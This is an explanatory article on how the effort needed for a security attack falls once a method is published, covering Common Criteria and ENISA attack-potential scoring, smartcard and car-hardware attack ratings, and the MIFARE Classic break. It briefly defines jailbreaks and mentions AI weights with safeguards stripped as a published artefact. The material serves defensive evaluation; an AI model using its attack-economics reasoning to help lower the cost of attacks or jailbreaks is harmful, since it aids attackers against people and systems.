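# Attack potential decay: how attacks on a deployed system become cheap once a method is published

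## What is attack potential, and how is it measured?

Attack potential measures how much effort it takes to attack a computer product. The laboratories that test products for security certificates calculate it from five factors: how long the attack takes, how much skill it requires, what the attacker must know about the product, how much access they need, and what equipment they need.

That effort can fall steeply once the method becomes public. In September 2004, a cyclist reported on an internet forum that a cheap household object would open a well-regarded U-shaped bicycle lock made by Kryptonite. Picking a lock of that type ordinarily took a special tool and some practice. Videos of the trick soon spread, and Kryptonite offered owners free replacements. The locks already in use had not changed, but a thief no longer needed the tool or the practice to open them.

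*Attack potential decay* is a descriptive name for this fall over time in the effort that a known attack requires. The certification standards do not define the term, although the effect was known when they were written. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual that evaluators follow, states that an attacker usually needs expertise to use equipment well, except when other people have built attack tools that require little expertise and released them for free on the internet.

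### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology products. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, sets the evaluation method, including how to score attack potential. A developer writes a document called a security target, which states what the product protects and how strong an attacker it should withstand, then hires an accredited laboratory to test the product. If the product passes, a certification body issues a certificate.

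Governments run the system together and accept one another's certificates. Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026) counts 18 member nations that issue certificates and 18 that only accept them. The sec-certs database *Common Criteria* holds 6,995 certificate records, and recent entries range from passport-chip software to the operating system of a Juniper network switch. National schemes in the European Union lost the power to issue new certificates at the start of March 2026, according to *One Year of EUCC* by the testing company atsec. That leaves a single EU-wide scheme, the EUCC. A certificate is only one part of a security review, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page warns against using it alone to judge risk.

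Whoever writes the security target uses the attack potential rating to set the strength of attacker that the product must resist. The evaluator uses it to decide whether a weakness matters, and a certification body decides the score if the laboratory and the developer cannot agree. The method has five levels of vulnerability assessment, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At AVA_VAN.4, the product must resist attackers of "moderate" attack potential. Evaluators call a remaining weakness residual if only a stronger attacker could exploit it, and the product can still pass.

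A residual weakness in a certified product is tolerable only while it is hard to exploit, and the effort required may fall while the certificate is still valid. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, gives five years as the typical validity. According to the same paper, the EU scheme's "substantial" certificates cover the first and second of the five levels, and its "high" certificates cover the third, fourth and fifth.

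### The five factors

An evaluator picks a level for each factor and reads off the points. These are the values in the general method of 2022:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
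| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not exploitable |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers the whole job: noticing that a weakness may exist, developing a way to use it, and carrying the attack through.

Expertise means general skill, as opposed to knowledge of one product. A layman has no particular skill. A proficient person is familiar with how products of this type behave. An expert understands the underlying algorithms, hardware and protocols, and knows the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only where separate steps of the attack require expert skill in quite different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Several proficient people still count as proficient.

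The EU has its own scoring rules for smartcards, written by its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which distinguish more sharply between expert and proficient attackers. In *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), an expert can invent an attack or build a newly published one, typically from a research paper. A proficient attacker can follow a procedure that someone else has worked out, adjusting settings much as a user's manual describes. By this definition, an attack described only in a research paper may still require an expert. The rating drops when someone turns the paper into a procedure, though a very complex procedure can keep the attack at expert level. ENISA also tells laboratories to rate the attack as an outsider would face it, without counting procedures that only the laboratory has.

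Knowledge of the target means knowledge of the particular product. Public information is available to anyone, restricted information is shared under non-disclosure agreements, sensitive information stays within certain teams at the developer, and critical information is limited to a few individuals. For designs that are public from the start, this factor adds little or nothing.

Window of opportunity is an awkward factor because it combines the length of access, the number of copies of the product that the attacker uses up, and the risk of detection. It can also rule out an attack completely, for example if the attack needs two weeks and the system changes its key every week. For smartcards, ENISA replaces this factor with "access", which is mostly a count of samples, on the assumption that an attacker can buy cards and work on them without a time limit. Using fewer than ten samples adds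 no points, and using more than a hundred adds the most.

Equipment ranges from tools anyone can buy or download, to tools that take some effort to acquire, to bespoke tools that are rare, controlled or very expensive. ENISA classifies smartcard equipment mainly by purchase price: up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. The agency expects to revise these tables from time to time because computing power grows and tools become cheaper and easier to find. A product's score can therefore fall over time even if nobody publishes anything about that product.

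The factors affect one another. An expert may do in a day what takes a proficient attacker a month, and better hardware can also save time.

### From points to a rating

The evaluator adds up the five values. Suppose an attack takes an expert (6 points) two months (7) and requires specialised equipment (4), restricted information (3) and easy access to the product (1), for a total of 21. The evaluator scores each successful attack this way, and the product fails if any of them scores below the claimed level.

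The smartcard rules work on the same principle with different numbers. They score the creation of an attack and its later repetition separately and add the two together, and they give extra points if the laboratory relied on special test samples. Totals therefore run higher, and the bands sit higher too:

| Product resists attackers with attack potential of | General method (2022) | EU smartcard document (February 2025) |
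|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0–9 | 0–15 |
| Basic | 10–13 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-basic | 14–19 | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 20–24 | 25–30 |
| High | 25 and above | 31 and above |

A score means little without knowing which table it came from. The 21 points above would give a product "moderate" resistance under the general method, but only "enhanced-basic" for a smartcard attack. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices* is a further set of EU rules for equipment such as payment terminals.

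The February 2025 version of the smartcard document was a draft for information and carried a notice at the front that it should not be treated as final or binding. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, an EU expert body, endorsed it on 11 March 2025, but the European Commission had not yet adopted it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) then put version 2 on the list of documents that apply under the EU scheme. The regulation took effect on 29 December 2025 for certifications begun from that date, while those already under way may keep to the earlier version. ENISA's web page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), now lists a final version 2, dated 16 December 2025, as the applicable text.

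The general method is also under revision. The points and bands here come from the 2022 text. In May 2026, ISO (2026) published a new edition of one part of the Common Criteria, the catalogue of security functions.

### How to read a score

The points are ordinal judgements, so they rank attacks by difficulty without measuring how much harder one is than another. The Common Criteria methodology cautions that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. An attack with 20 points should be harder than one with 10, but nobody has shown that it is twice as hard or costs twice as much. Going from layman to proficient adds three points, and so does going from one month of work to two, but there is no reason to think the training and the extra month would cost an attacker the same. Even ENISA's equipment prices only sort tools into classes, and the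 agency states that they are not the cost of an attack.

A worked example in the general method shows how much judgement even a simple calculation requires. Users of an imaginary system choose a pass number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no consecutive runs. In the worst case, the user picks four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, minus 14 runs, or 5,026. The terminal locks after repeated failures, which limits an attacker to 60 guesses an hour. On average, an attacker finds the right number after 2,513 guesses, or about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment and no inside knowledge could carry out this attack, and the published total is 1, for an attack that takes between a day and a week.

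But the text also assumes "easy" access, which adds another point. "Easy" is defined as access for less than a day, so 42 hours at a terminal looks more like "moderate", which adds four. The total could reasonably be 1, 2 or 5. All three fall in the lowest band, so the choice doesn't affect the rating here, but the same latitude near a boundary could decide whether a product passes. Malacario and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe the whole analysis as too generic and subjective.

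The scale also fails to distinguish between attack times at either end. In the general method, an attack that takes 20 minutes and one that takes 20 hours both score zero for time, and an attack that takes seven months scores the same as one that takes seven years. This makes decay harder to track, because once a layman with a laptop can carry out an attack in a day, the attack can become much easier still and the score will hardly change. The smartcard table does a little better because it separates attacks that take under an hour from those that take under a day.

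The standard uses "attack potential" to mean both the effort that an attack needs and the capacity that an attacker has. In one example from the general method, a product claims the highest level of resistance but falls to an attack of 21 points. The attack is rated "high" because it takes an attacker of high potential to carry it out. The product is rated as resistant only to "moderate" attackers because that attack succeeded. Both labels are correct, but a reader who sees only one could easily mistake it for the other. Decay concerns the effort, since publishing a method can reduce the skill that a particular attack demands without making any attacker more skilled in general.

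### Terms for AI systems

Four more terms are necessary before the same idea can apply to AI models:

- A **closed service** is an AI model that runs on its provider's computers and that users reach only through an app or a programming interface.
- **Open weights** are model parameters, the numbers that a model acquires in training, that anyone can download, run and modify.
- A **safeguard** is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs.
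- A **jailbreak** is an input or technique that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests.

The official scale does not yet fit these systems well. Its central concept, the target of evaluation, was developed around products that customers install on site. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026), from the committee that maintains the standards, describes a study of whether that concept suits cloud services and AI. The committee is also drafting an attack potential table for AI, ISO/IEC 25959, which was at the working-draft stage in March 2026. The draft mainly covers image recognition, for uses such as face recognition and self-driving cars, so anyone scoring a chatbot jailbreak has to adapt a table made for something else.

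## Why does an attack cost less after the first time?

The first person to break a product tries ideas that fail, builds or adjusts equipment, and finds out which measurements matter. Someone who repeats the attack with good instructions can skip much of this work.

In *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks*, a report on fooling fingerprint and face recognition, Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014) write that finding a way in may take extensive research, while using it after publication may be simple and fast. The general Common Criteria method hides this difference because it rates finding and using the attack together with a single score, which they call an important drawback.

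The smartcard rules therefore score the work of demonstrating an attack separately from the work of repeating it, for example once somebody has put a script on the internet. ENISA explains that people who rely on smartcard certificates need to know both.

### Identification and exploitation

**Identification** is the work of creating an attack and showing that it succeeds on the target, including building any test equipment. The evaluator can stop some experiments early, but if a test reveals only part of a secret key, the evaluator must explain how an attacker would realistically get the rest and count that effort too.

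Identification produces a **script**, a step-by-step description of how to carry out the attack. **Exploitation** means using that script on another instance of the same product. Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, a presentation for the industry group behind the rules, draws the same distinction.

ENISA assumes that a different person carries out the exploitation and has the script and all the relevant background information. The exploitation score should therefore reflect what a newcomer with instructions would need. For example, the discoverer of an attack that disturbs a chip at a precise moment may have had to reverse-engineer the chip's hardware or software to find the right moment and the right spot. The script contains both, so the newcomer only has to measure time, which saves effort and may also lower the skill required.

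The follower also gets knowledge of the product from the script. ENISA expects the script to include whatever the discoverer had to learn, and says exploitation does not usually require sensitive or critical information. If the discoverer wrote complex analysis software, the evaluator counts that work in identification and must not count it again in exploitation.

Evaluators often estimate the exploitation values instead of carrying out the full attack a second time, so the follower's effort in an evaluation report may be an estimate for an attack that nobody has yet repeated. Evaluators must justify these estimates, and the developer can challenge them.

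The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies sign-in products, also applies this split to software. There, identification often takes a skilled reverse engineer, but anyone who can download the tools may be able to carry out the exploitation. But phones vary more than smartcards do, and an attack that works on one model may fail on another. The group therefore added a factor called replicability, which counts only in exploitation. It adds no points if the attack works across a wide range of devices, and six if it works on very few.

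In biometrics, the discoverer of an attack may pass on a recipe for a physical object. Tekampe and colleagues describe a "golden fake", such as an artificial finger made from a particular material, that almost always gets past a given scanner within a few tries. Finding the material and the method may take a long time, but they assume that the follower already has both, so their scheme gives exploitation no separate points for time or for knowledge of the product. The scheme counts any difficulty in using the fake on the real system, such as a guard or a limit on attempts, under window of opportunity.

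### Why repeated work scores higher

These are the smartcard points for elapsed time:

| Elapsed time | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| Over four months | 6 | 10 |

A laboratory rarely spends more than three months attacking a product, so the evaluator may use the last row only if measurements justify extrapolating that far.

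Just under a day of work earns one point in identification and three in exploitation. ENISA does not explain the difference, which also appears in Merle's older presentation, where the values match ENISA's in every row except the last. The closest thing to an explanation is in *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2020), which points out that a very high initial cost deters attackers with small budgets, while a high cost of repetition stops an attack from scaling. For example, a thief who needs a month for each card cannot rob many people, even if the method was cheap to learn.

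The points for the other factors fit this explanation. Equipment and product samples, which a follower has to provide, score higher in exploitation than in identification. Expert skill and closely guarded information, which a script can largely replace, score slightly lower. ENISA also sets a lower limit on the number of samples a follower can use up. For a production run of 20,000, it treats an attack as impractical if it needs at least 1,025 samples in identification or at least 248 in exploitation.

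Followers may also have less time. A discoverer can buy a card and study it for months, but a follower may want a particular person's card, and that person will report it missing. ENISA gives the example of a system that deactivates a lost card's keys within days, which makes an attack useless if it takes a week to extract them.

The FIDO Alliance also gives more weight to time spent repeating an attack, as the smartcard rules do, for every duration over an hour. CEN's working draft on feeding deepfakes into face recognition systems, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), does the same for most durations.

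Because of this weighting, comparing the two columns directly is misleading. A discoverer who works for just under a month and a follower who works for just under a day both get three points for time.

### A worked example

*Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust* (Thiebeauld, 2015) scores an attack that uses statistical analysis to extract a complete encryption key from a secure element, a chip built to protect secrets such as payment keys.

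| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Fewer than ten samples: 0 | Fewer than ten samples: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **17** | **9** |

The sum is 26, in the "moderate" band of 25 to 30. The example assumes that the product needs 31, so it is five points short.

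Both people need the same equipment and access, but the follower needs less time, expertise and information. The work takes a day instead of a month, a proficient person can do it instead of an expert, and the developer's most closely held information is no longer necessary. The points understate the change because the exploitation column is weighted more heavily. If an evaluator used the identification points for the follower's work, it would score 6 (1 for time, 2 for expertise and 3 for equipment), against 17 for the discoverer's. The rules do not provide for this calculation, but it compares the two people on the same scale.

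Schröder's *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards* gives three more cases, based on theoretical chip designs. Reading signals from lines inside a chip scores 13 for identification and 10 for exploitation, a total of 23. Disturbing a chip that lacks suitable sensors has the same scores. Analysing a chip's power consumption scores 17 and 10, a total of 27, partly because the evaluator used a special test sample. In all three cases, only identification requires an expert. Exploitation also finishes sooner, within a week instead of a month, but scores four points for time, compared with three for identification.

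### When a technique is no longer new

A new type of attack often works on many products. Once someone has developed it, should later evaluations still count the months spent inventing it?

Under ENISA's rules, developing an attack technique earns points for time and expertise only until a set date. The certification body chooses this date, and the EU scheme then harmonises it. The older industry document that ENISA adapted calls an attack "mature" once the date has passed. The smartcard rules therefore formally allow for attack potential decay, although they do not use that name.

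Thiebeauld's example shows how far the score could fall. The identification column contains three points for time and five for expertise, so the rule can remove eight at most. Suppose that the critical information about the chip then leaks and becomes public as well, which removes another six:

| Situation | Identification | Exploitation | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 17 | 9 | 26 | Moderate |
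| Technique no longer new | 9 | 9 | 18 | Basic |
| Critical information also public | 3 | 9 | 12 | No rating |

The last two rows are illustrations and not part of Thiebeauld's presentation. They show the largest possible reductions, assuming that all of the discoverer's time and skill went into the general technique and none into this chip. The same maximum deduction would lower Schröder's two 23-point attacks to 15 points, which is also too low for any rating.

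A known technique seldom works on a new product without changes, and evaluators still count the effort of adapting it. If they have to adjust their analysis software for a particular chip, ENISA tells them to score that work separately. Adapting a complex attack to a new target can also count as expert work under ENISA's definitions.

Suppose the technique is mature, but an expert still needs several days to adapt it to the chip in Thiebeauld's example. Identification then scores two points for time, five for expertise, six for knowledge and three for equipment. With the nine points for exploitation, the total is 25, one point below the original and still "moderate". The same rule could lower this product's total by one point or eight, depending on how much of the earlier work carries over. ENISA says it cannot give general guidance on attacks that build on the findings of a previous evaluation.

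The exploitation score stays at nine in every row of the table because the follower already had a script and never needed the critical information. The cut-off date and the leak help only people who have no script for this chip and want to develop the attack themselves.

### When every unit shares the same secret

Repeating an attack can take almost no effort if the discoverer obtains a secret that works everywhere. If a manufacturer stores the same master key in the permanent memory of every card, for example, an attacker who reads and decodes that memory on one card can include the key in the script. ENISA's general rule is that exploitation earns no points in this situation.

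Thiebeauld does not say whether the key in the example is unique to one chip. If every chip used the same key, the nine exploitation points would no longer count, and the total would drop from 26 ("moderate") to 17 ("basic"). If the technique were also mature, the total could be as low as nine.

A shared secret also gives the discoverer more time. Blocking a lost card protects its owner if the key is unique to that card, but not if the key works across the whole system. ENISA notes that an attack on a system-wide key may succeed even if it takes a year. Where evaluators need a general limit, it suggests three to five years, which is roughly how long it takes for a new generation of cards to replace the old one.

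An attack on car keys also became easier to repeat. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reviews ten published attacks on vehicle electronics, including a 2008 attack on a remote entry system. The researchers needed ten power measurements to clone a transmitter. With the manufacturer's key, they could clone one from two intercepted radio messages. A later attacker who has that key still has to intercept the messages, so an exploitation score of zero is a convention and does not mean that repeating the attack takes no effort.

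### A large drop in the car industry

Breier and Hou also calculate how a score changes from the first attacker to a follower. They use an example scale from ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. The scale derives from the general method and has the same five factors, but it expresses the result as *feasibility*. A lower total means an easier attack, so totals up to 13 are rated high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

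Under this standard, analysts give identification and exploitation a single score based on what experts know at the time, so the score can change abruptly when somebody publishes an attack on a family of components. Before publication, an attacker may need weeks or months to study the hardware, whereas a later attacker can follow the published procedure with the same equipment.

The table lists Breier and Hou's totals for four attacks on hardware without specific protection. "Free access" covers an owner with their own car or an analyst with a spare part on a laboratory bench.

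| Attack | First attacker, free access | Follower, free access | Follower in a workshop | Follower tampering with someone else's car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data through an open debugging port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
| Disturbing the voltage during an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Recovering a key by power analysis | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
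| Electromagnetic disturbance of a start-up or update check | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

The electromagnetic attack's score falls the most, from 27 points to 11 when both attackers have free access. Its feasibility rises from very low to high, although the hardware has not changed. The open port's score barely changes because there was little to discover.

The electromagnetic attack's score falls by 16 points, all from elapsed time. The first attacker takes between one and six months, which scores 17, while the follower takes up to a week, which scores one. Both need the same equipment, and the follower still has to be an expert because the right position and timing differ from one target to the next.

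The time scale exaggerates this drop because it jumps from four points for up to a month of work to 17 for up to six months. If the first attacker had finished within a month, the total would have fallen by only three points, from 14 to 11. An attack that takes two months scores 17 for time on this scale, but only seven on the finer scale of the general Common Criteria method. With the finer scale, if the first attacker took two months, the electromagnetic attack's total would fall from 17 to 11, which is less than half the drop in points for the same saving in time.

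The totals also depend on judgement. Breier and Hou derived the levels from published attacks, including one that took about three days to extract a complete copy of a component's software, but they note that other analysts might choose different levels. They have not measured how consistently analysts would apply their method, so the direction of the change is easier to trust than its exact size. They consider the change important enough to propose that analysts should normally rate hardware attacks for a follower.

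Published instructions don't give an attacker access to the target, so difficult access can cancel part of the reduction in points. If the attacker has to remove a part from another person's car and put it back unnoticed, the electromagnetic attack gets ten points for window of opportunity, which brings its total back up to 21.

### The average cost per use

Since points do not measure cost, a simple formula in money makes the effect of repetition clearer. Let *I* be the cost of identification, *E* the cost of each exploitation, and *N* the number of times that anyone uses the attack. The total cost is *I* + *N* × *E*, and the average cost per use is:

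**I/N + E**

Suppose that an attack costs €100,000 to develop and €500 to carry out each time. These are invented figures.

| Number of uses | Development cost per use | Cost of carrying it out | Average cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100,000 | €500 | €100,500 |
| 10 | €10,000 | €500 | €10,500 |
| 100 | €1,000 | €500 | €1,500 |
| 1,000 | €100 | €500 | €600 |
| 10,000 | €10 | €500 | €510 |

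The average falls steeply at first and then levels off just above €500. It cannot go below *E*, however many people use the attack. With a shared master key, *E* is close to zero, so the average keeps falling towards zero.

The formula also shows why a defender should care about both costs. With ten uses, doubling the development cost raises the average from €10,500 to €20,500, while doubling the cost of repetition raises it only to €11,000. With 1,000 uses, doubling the cost of repetition has the larger effect, adding €500 to the average, compared with €100 for doubling the development cost. The two costs contribute equally to the average at 200 uses, which is *I* divided by *E*.

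Whether the attack is profitable depends on how much each use earns. If each use earns €1,000, the attacker gains €500 a time and recovers the development cost after 200 uses. If each earns only €400, the attacker loses €100 every time, so repeating the attack only increases the loss. Yuce and colleagues make this point about scaling.

The average applies to one group that keeps repeating its own attack, or to all the attackers taken together. Individual attackers pay different amounts. The discoverer pays €100,500 for the first successful attack, while a follower who gets the script free pays €500 for theirs. The formula also treats *E* as fixed, although better tools could lower it and new defences could raise it.

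### When attackers do not share

All of this assumes that later attackers get the script. ENISA assumes full sharing, which it calls a worst case in a footnote. That assumption may not hold for attacks carried out for profit, because rival criminal organisations would have to share their methods.

A gang that keeps an attack secret can still reduce its own cost per use by writing a script, giving it to less skilled members and spreading the development cost over every use. Secrecy prevents other gangs from sharing that saving. Suppose that five gangs each develop the €100,000 attack above independently and use it 100 times. Together they spend €500,000 on development for 500 uses, so the average cost per use is €1,500, including the €500 needed to carry out each attack. If one gang had developed it and shared the script with the other four, the average would have been €700.

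A gang might also sell its method. The buyer would then spend more than someone who copied the method for free, because they would pay for the script as well as for each use. But they would have little reason to pay more for the script than it would cost to develop the attack from scratch.

Assuming that attackers fully share their methods is the cautious choice for certification, because it guards against overrating a product whose attack later becomes public. The assumption is less reliable for predicting what criminals will do, because that depends on how often methods reach other attackers and how long that takes.

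## What does publishing a method give away, and what stays expensive?

When attackers share a method, they may share anything from a rumour to a finished program. A conference speaker can announce that a product is broken but withhold the details, while someone else posts a tool that carries out the whole attack. The tool saves later attackers far more effort than the announcement does.

### Six forms of publication

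The standards score factors and not forms of publication, so this table is an interpretation of their definitions.

| What becomes public | Which factors it lowers | What a follower still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| News that an attack exists | Elapsed time, slightly | Find the weakness and develop the attack |
| A description, such as a research paper | Elapsed time and knowledge of the target | Turn the description into a working procedure |
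| A security fix that reveals the flaw | Elapsed time and knowledge of the target | Work out the flaw, write the attack and find products without the fix |
| Demonstration code | Elapsed time, knowledge of the target and some expertise | Adapt the code to a real target |
| A packaged tool | Elapsed time, knowledge of the target, most expertise, and equipment if software is enough | Get access, and any hardware |
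| A finished artefact, such as an extracted key | Potentially everything except access | Use it on a target that accepts it |

Other researchers learn from news of an attack which product to look at and that the search is worthwhile, even though the news contains no instructions. A paper also describes the method and makes public any secret about the product that it includes.

A security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs even if the developer explains nothing, because anyone with the old and new versions of the program can compare them and see what changed. In 2008, the computer scientist David Brumley and colleagues showed that software could do much of this work. Their tool generated attacks on five Microsoft programs from the updates that fixed them. Such an attack only works on copies that have not been updated, so a fix makes the attack easier but also reduces the number of targets.

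Demonstration code proves that a flaw is real, often on only one version of one device. A packaged tool works on more versions and devices and requires less of its user.

A finished artefact is the result of an attack, so its user may not have to carry out the attack at all. Examples include a master key that works on every card and a copy of an AI model's weights with the safeguards removed. But the key to a single card opens only that card, so publishing it gives other attackers almost nothing.

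### How a program replaces skill

ENISA's skill levels correspond roughly to the forms in which a method is published. An expert can work from a paper, and a proficient attacker can work from a detailed procedure. In practice, a layman needs a packaged tool that automates the decisions, because he or she cannot tell a wrong setting from a faulty device.

A procedure can also lower the skill needed to attack similar products. If no exact procedure exists for a product, but an available one doesn't differ significantly from what the attack requires, ENISA allows the evaluator to rate the attacker as proficient.

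Once an expert has written a program that carries out an attack, other people can use it without having the expert's skill. The FIDO Alliance counts an expert's services with their own customised tools as specialised equipment, which adds three points in exploitation. It counts leaks and public exploits as standard equipment, which adds none. An expert who releases their tools therefore removes points for both expertise and equipment.

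In the numerical example below, the levels are invented, and the points come from the FIDO Alliance's exploitation column. All three followers attack the same app, using only public information about it.

| Factor | Follower with a paper | Follower with a detailed procedure | Follower with a packaged tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 6 | Up to a week: 4 | Up to an hour: 0 |
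| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 3 | Layman: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 3 | Standard: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Moderate: 3 | Moderate: 3 | Moderate: 3 |
| Replicability | Moderate: 3 | Moderate: 3 | Moderate: 3 |
| **Total** | **20** | **16** | **6** |

The follower with the tool can download it instead of doing a month of expert work. The follower with the paper could gain the same advantage by writing the tool or having an AI agent rebuild it from the paper. The remaining six points are for getting access to the app and for differences between phones. A better tool might work on more phones and so reduce the points for phone differences, but the attacker would still need the victim's device.

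Points for equipment fall more slowly. In *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), a guide for laboratories that test chips for connected devices, GlobalPlatform expects some bespoke equipment to become specialised over time and some specialised equipment to become standard. On the guide's scale, these changes would lower the exploitation points for equipment from six to four and from four to two, respectively.

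### From an announcement to a €40 device

The MIFARE Classic, a contactless smartcard for public transport and building access, went through several of these stages in less than a year. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans et al., 2008) puts the number in use at about 200 million, or 85% of the contactless smartcard market. The card protected its data with 48-bit keys and a cipher whose design the manufacturer, NXP, kept secret.

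Karsten Nohl, Henryk Plötz and a researcher known as Starbug had reconstructed that cipher. They announced their work at a hacker conference in Germany on 28 December 2007, according to UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008). Their slides, on the Chaos Computer Club's conference site (2007), outline how they worked out the circuit from photographs of the chip and checked the result against radio traffic between cards and readers. They withheld some details, including part of the cipher.

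A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands worked out the missing part differently, by studying the messages between cards and readers and making educated guesses based on a public description of a related NXP cipher. Garcia and colleagues call the announcement a great stimulus, although it lacked the details they needed. Holding back those details therefore delayed other experts by months at most.

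The Dutch government was particularly interested because the country was about to introduce the card nationwide as a public transport ticket, the OV-chipkaart. In February 2008, the research organisation TNO published a security analysis for the company behind the ticket. TNO concluded that the card needed replacing, but it based its estimate of the effort an attack would take on equipment that a single group had developed privately.

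That estimate was soon out of date. In March, The Register (2008) reported that Nohl could break many cards in under ten minutes on a typical PC. The same month, *A Practical Attack on the MIFARE Classic* (de Koning Gans, Hoepman and Garcia, 2008) presented a low-cost way to recover secret information from the card's memory. By the end of March, TNO had revised its conclusion. A letter to parliament on 14 April, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Verkeer en Waterstaat* (Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat, 2008), reported outside reviewers' findings that TNO had relied too heavily on the current state of technology and that cheaper, faster and simpler methods were already known.

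In *Contra-expertise beoordeling van de veiligheidsanalyse van de Nederlandse OV-Chipkaart door TNO*, reviewers from Royal Holloway, University of London, predicted a stream of follow-up papers with better attacks using much less specialised and costly equipment. They also expected the publicity to tempt other expert teams to work out the remaining details.

Later results matched the prediction. Nohl (2008) compared several methods in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that summer, and the Radboud group published its fastest attack in October.

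| Date | Time to find a key | Equipment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Under 10 minutes in many cases | Typical PC | The Register |
| Summer 2008 | 50 minutes, by trying every key | Computing cluster costing $100,000 | Nohl |
| Summer 2008 | 30 seconds, with a better method | PC | Nohl |
| October 2008 | Under a second | Ordinary computer, plus a radio device with about €40 of parts | Garcia and colleagues |

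The attacks need different kinds of access, so the times are not a strict series. The prices also cover different things, because the cluster searched for the key while the €40 device communicated with the card reader. The 2,500-fold difference between them therefore doesn't measure how much cheaper the attack became. The useful comparison is between the two methods in Nohl's talk. The $100,000 cluster became unnecessary because the method improved, not because computers became that much cheaper in a few months. All these figures leave out the researchers' labour, which was probably the largest cost of discovery.

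Access became easier too. The October attack needed a genuine card reader. *Wirelessly Pickpocketing a Mifare Classic Card*, by Garcia, van Rossum and colleagues, then described attacks that needed only wireless contact with the card.

Expertise changed least of the five factors in this period. A reader of the October paper still needed the skill to build and program the radio device. The paper made the attack easy for people with that skill, but a layman would have needed someone to turn it into a ready-made tool first.

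The first team also showed how software can take over skilled work. Nohl, Evans and colleagues report in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* that they first traced the connections between the chip's components by hand, which took considerable effort and led to frequent mistakes. They later wrote scripts that correctly found more than 95% of the metal connections, and a person could easily spot the few errors. They called this result preliminary because they had not yet tried the scripts on other chips or with other users.

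### What a download does not include

Some of the special equipment used in attacks is now cheap enough to be a minor obstacle. According to Breier and Hou, equipment for disturbing a chip's voltage starts at tens of US dollars, and equipment for electromagnetic pulses at a few hundred. They still score both as specialised, which earns a product four points on the car industry's scale even though an attacker on a small budget could afford some of these tools. ENISA, however, lists a workstation for voltage disturbances as standard.

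At the other end of the range, some microscopes and ion-beam machines cost more than €200,000. According to ENISA, manufacturers usually control most of the second-hand market in such tools. The agency also expects any attack that requires bespoke equipment to rate at least "moderate". But both ENISA and GlobalPlatform allow a lower equipment class if an attacker can rent the machine.

An attacker who knows how to copy a card wirelessly still has to get close to it. Software can also be hard to access. The FIDO Alliance rates access as difficult if the attacker has to enrol in a service that confirms each person's identity through a separate channel, a check that instructions for the attack do not help anyone pass.

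**Tuning for each unit.** A script may show where a chip's weak spot is, but the follower may still have to search for the best settings on their own target. ENISA likewise notes that laboratories that find weak spots on special test samples still have to optimise the attack on the final product. Breier and Hou normally rate hardware attacks for a follower, and make an exception only if evidence shows that an attacker must repeat the search for every unit. A car can stay on the road for well over a decade, which gives followers time to find the settings.

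Giving each card its own keys also makes an attacker repeat work. Royal Holloway found no way to derive the master key of the Dutch ticket system from knowledge of the MIFARE cipher. A thief would have had to recover keys card by card, so no single published key could have opened the whole system. But when an attack takes one second, repeating it for each card is only a small obstacle.

A published attack may still succeed only some of the time, or destroy the product when it fails. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and ruins the card if it fails. An attacker following the published method will need 20 cards on average, and about one in ten such attackers will still have failed after 45. ENISA's table adds only two points in exploitation for an attack that uses 20 cards. The failures only add expense if the attacker can buy as many cards as they like, but an attacker who wants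 one particular person's card has a 95% chance of destroying it.

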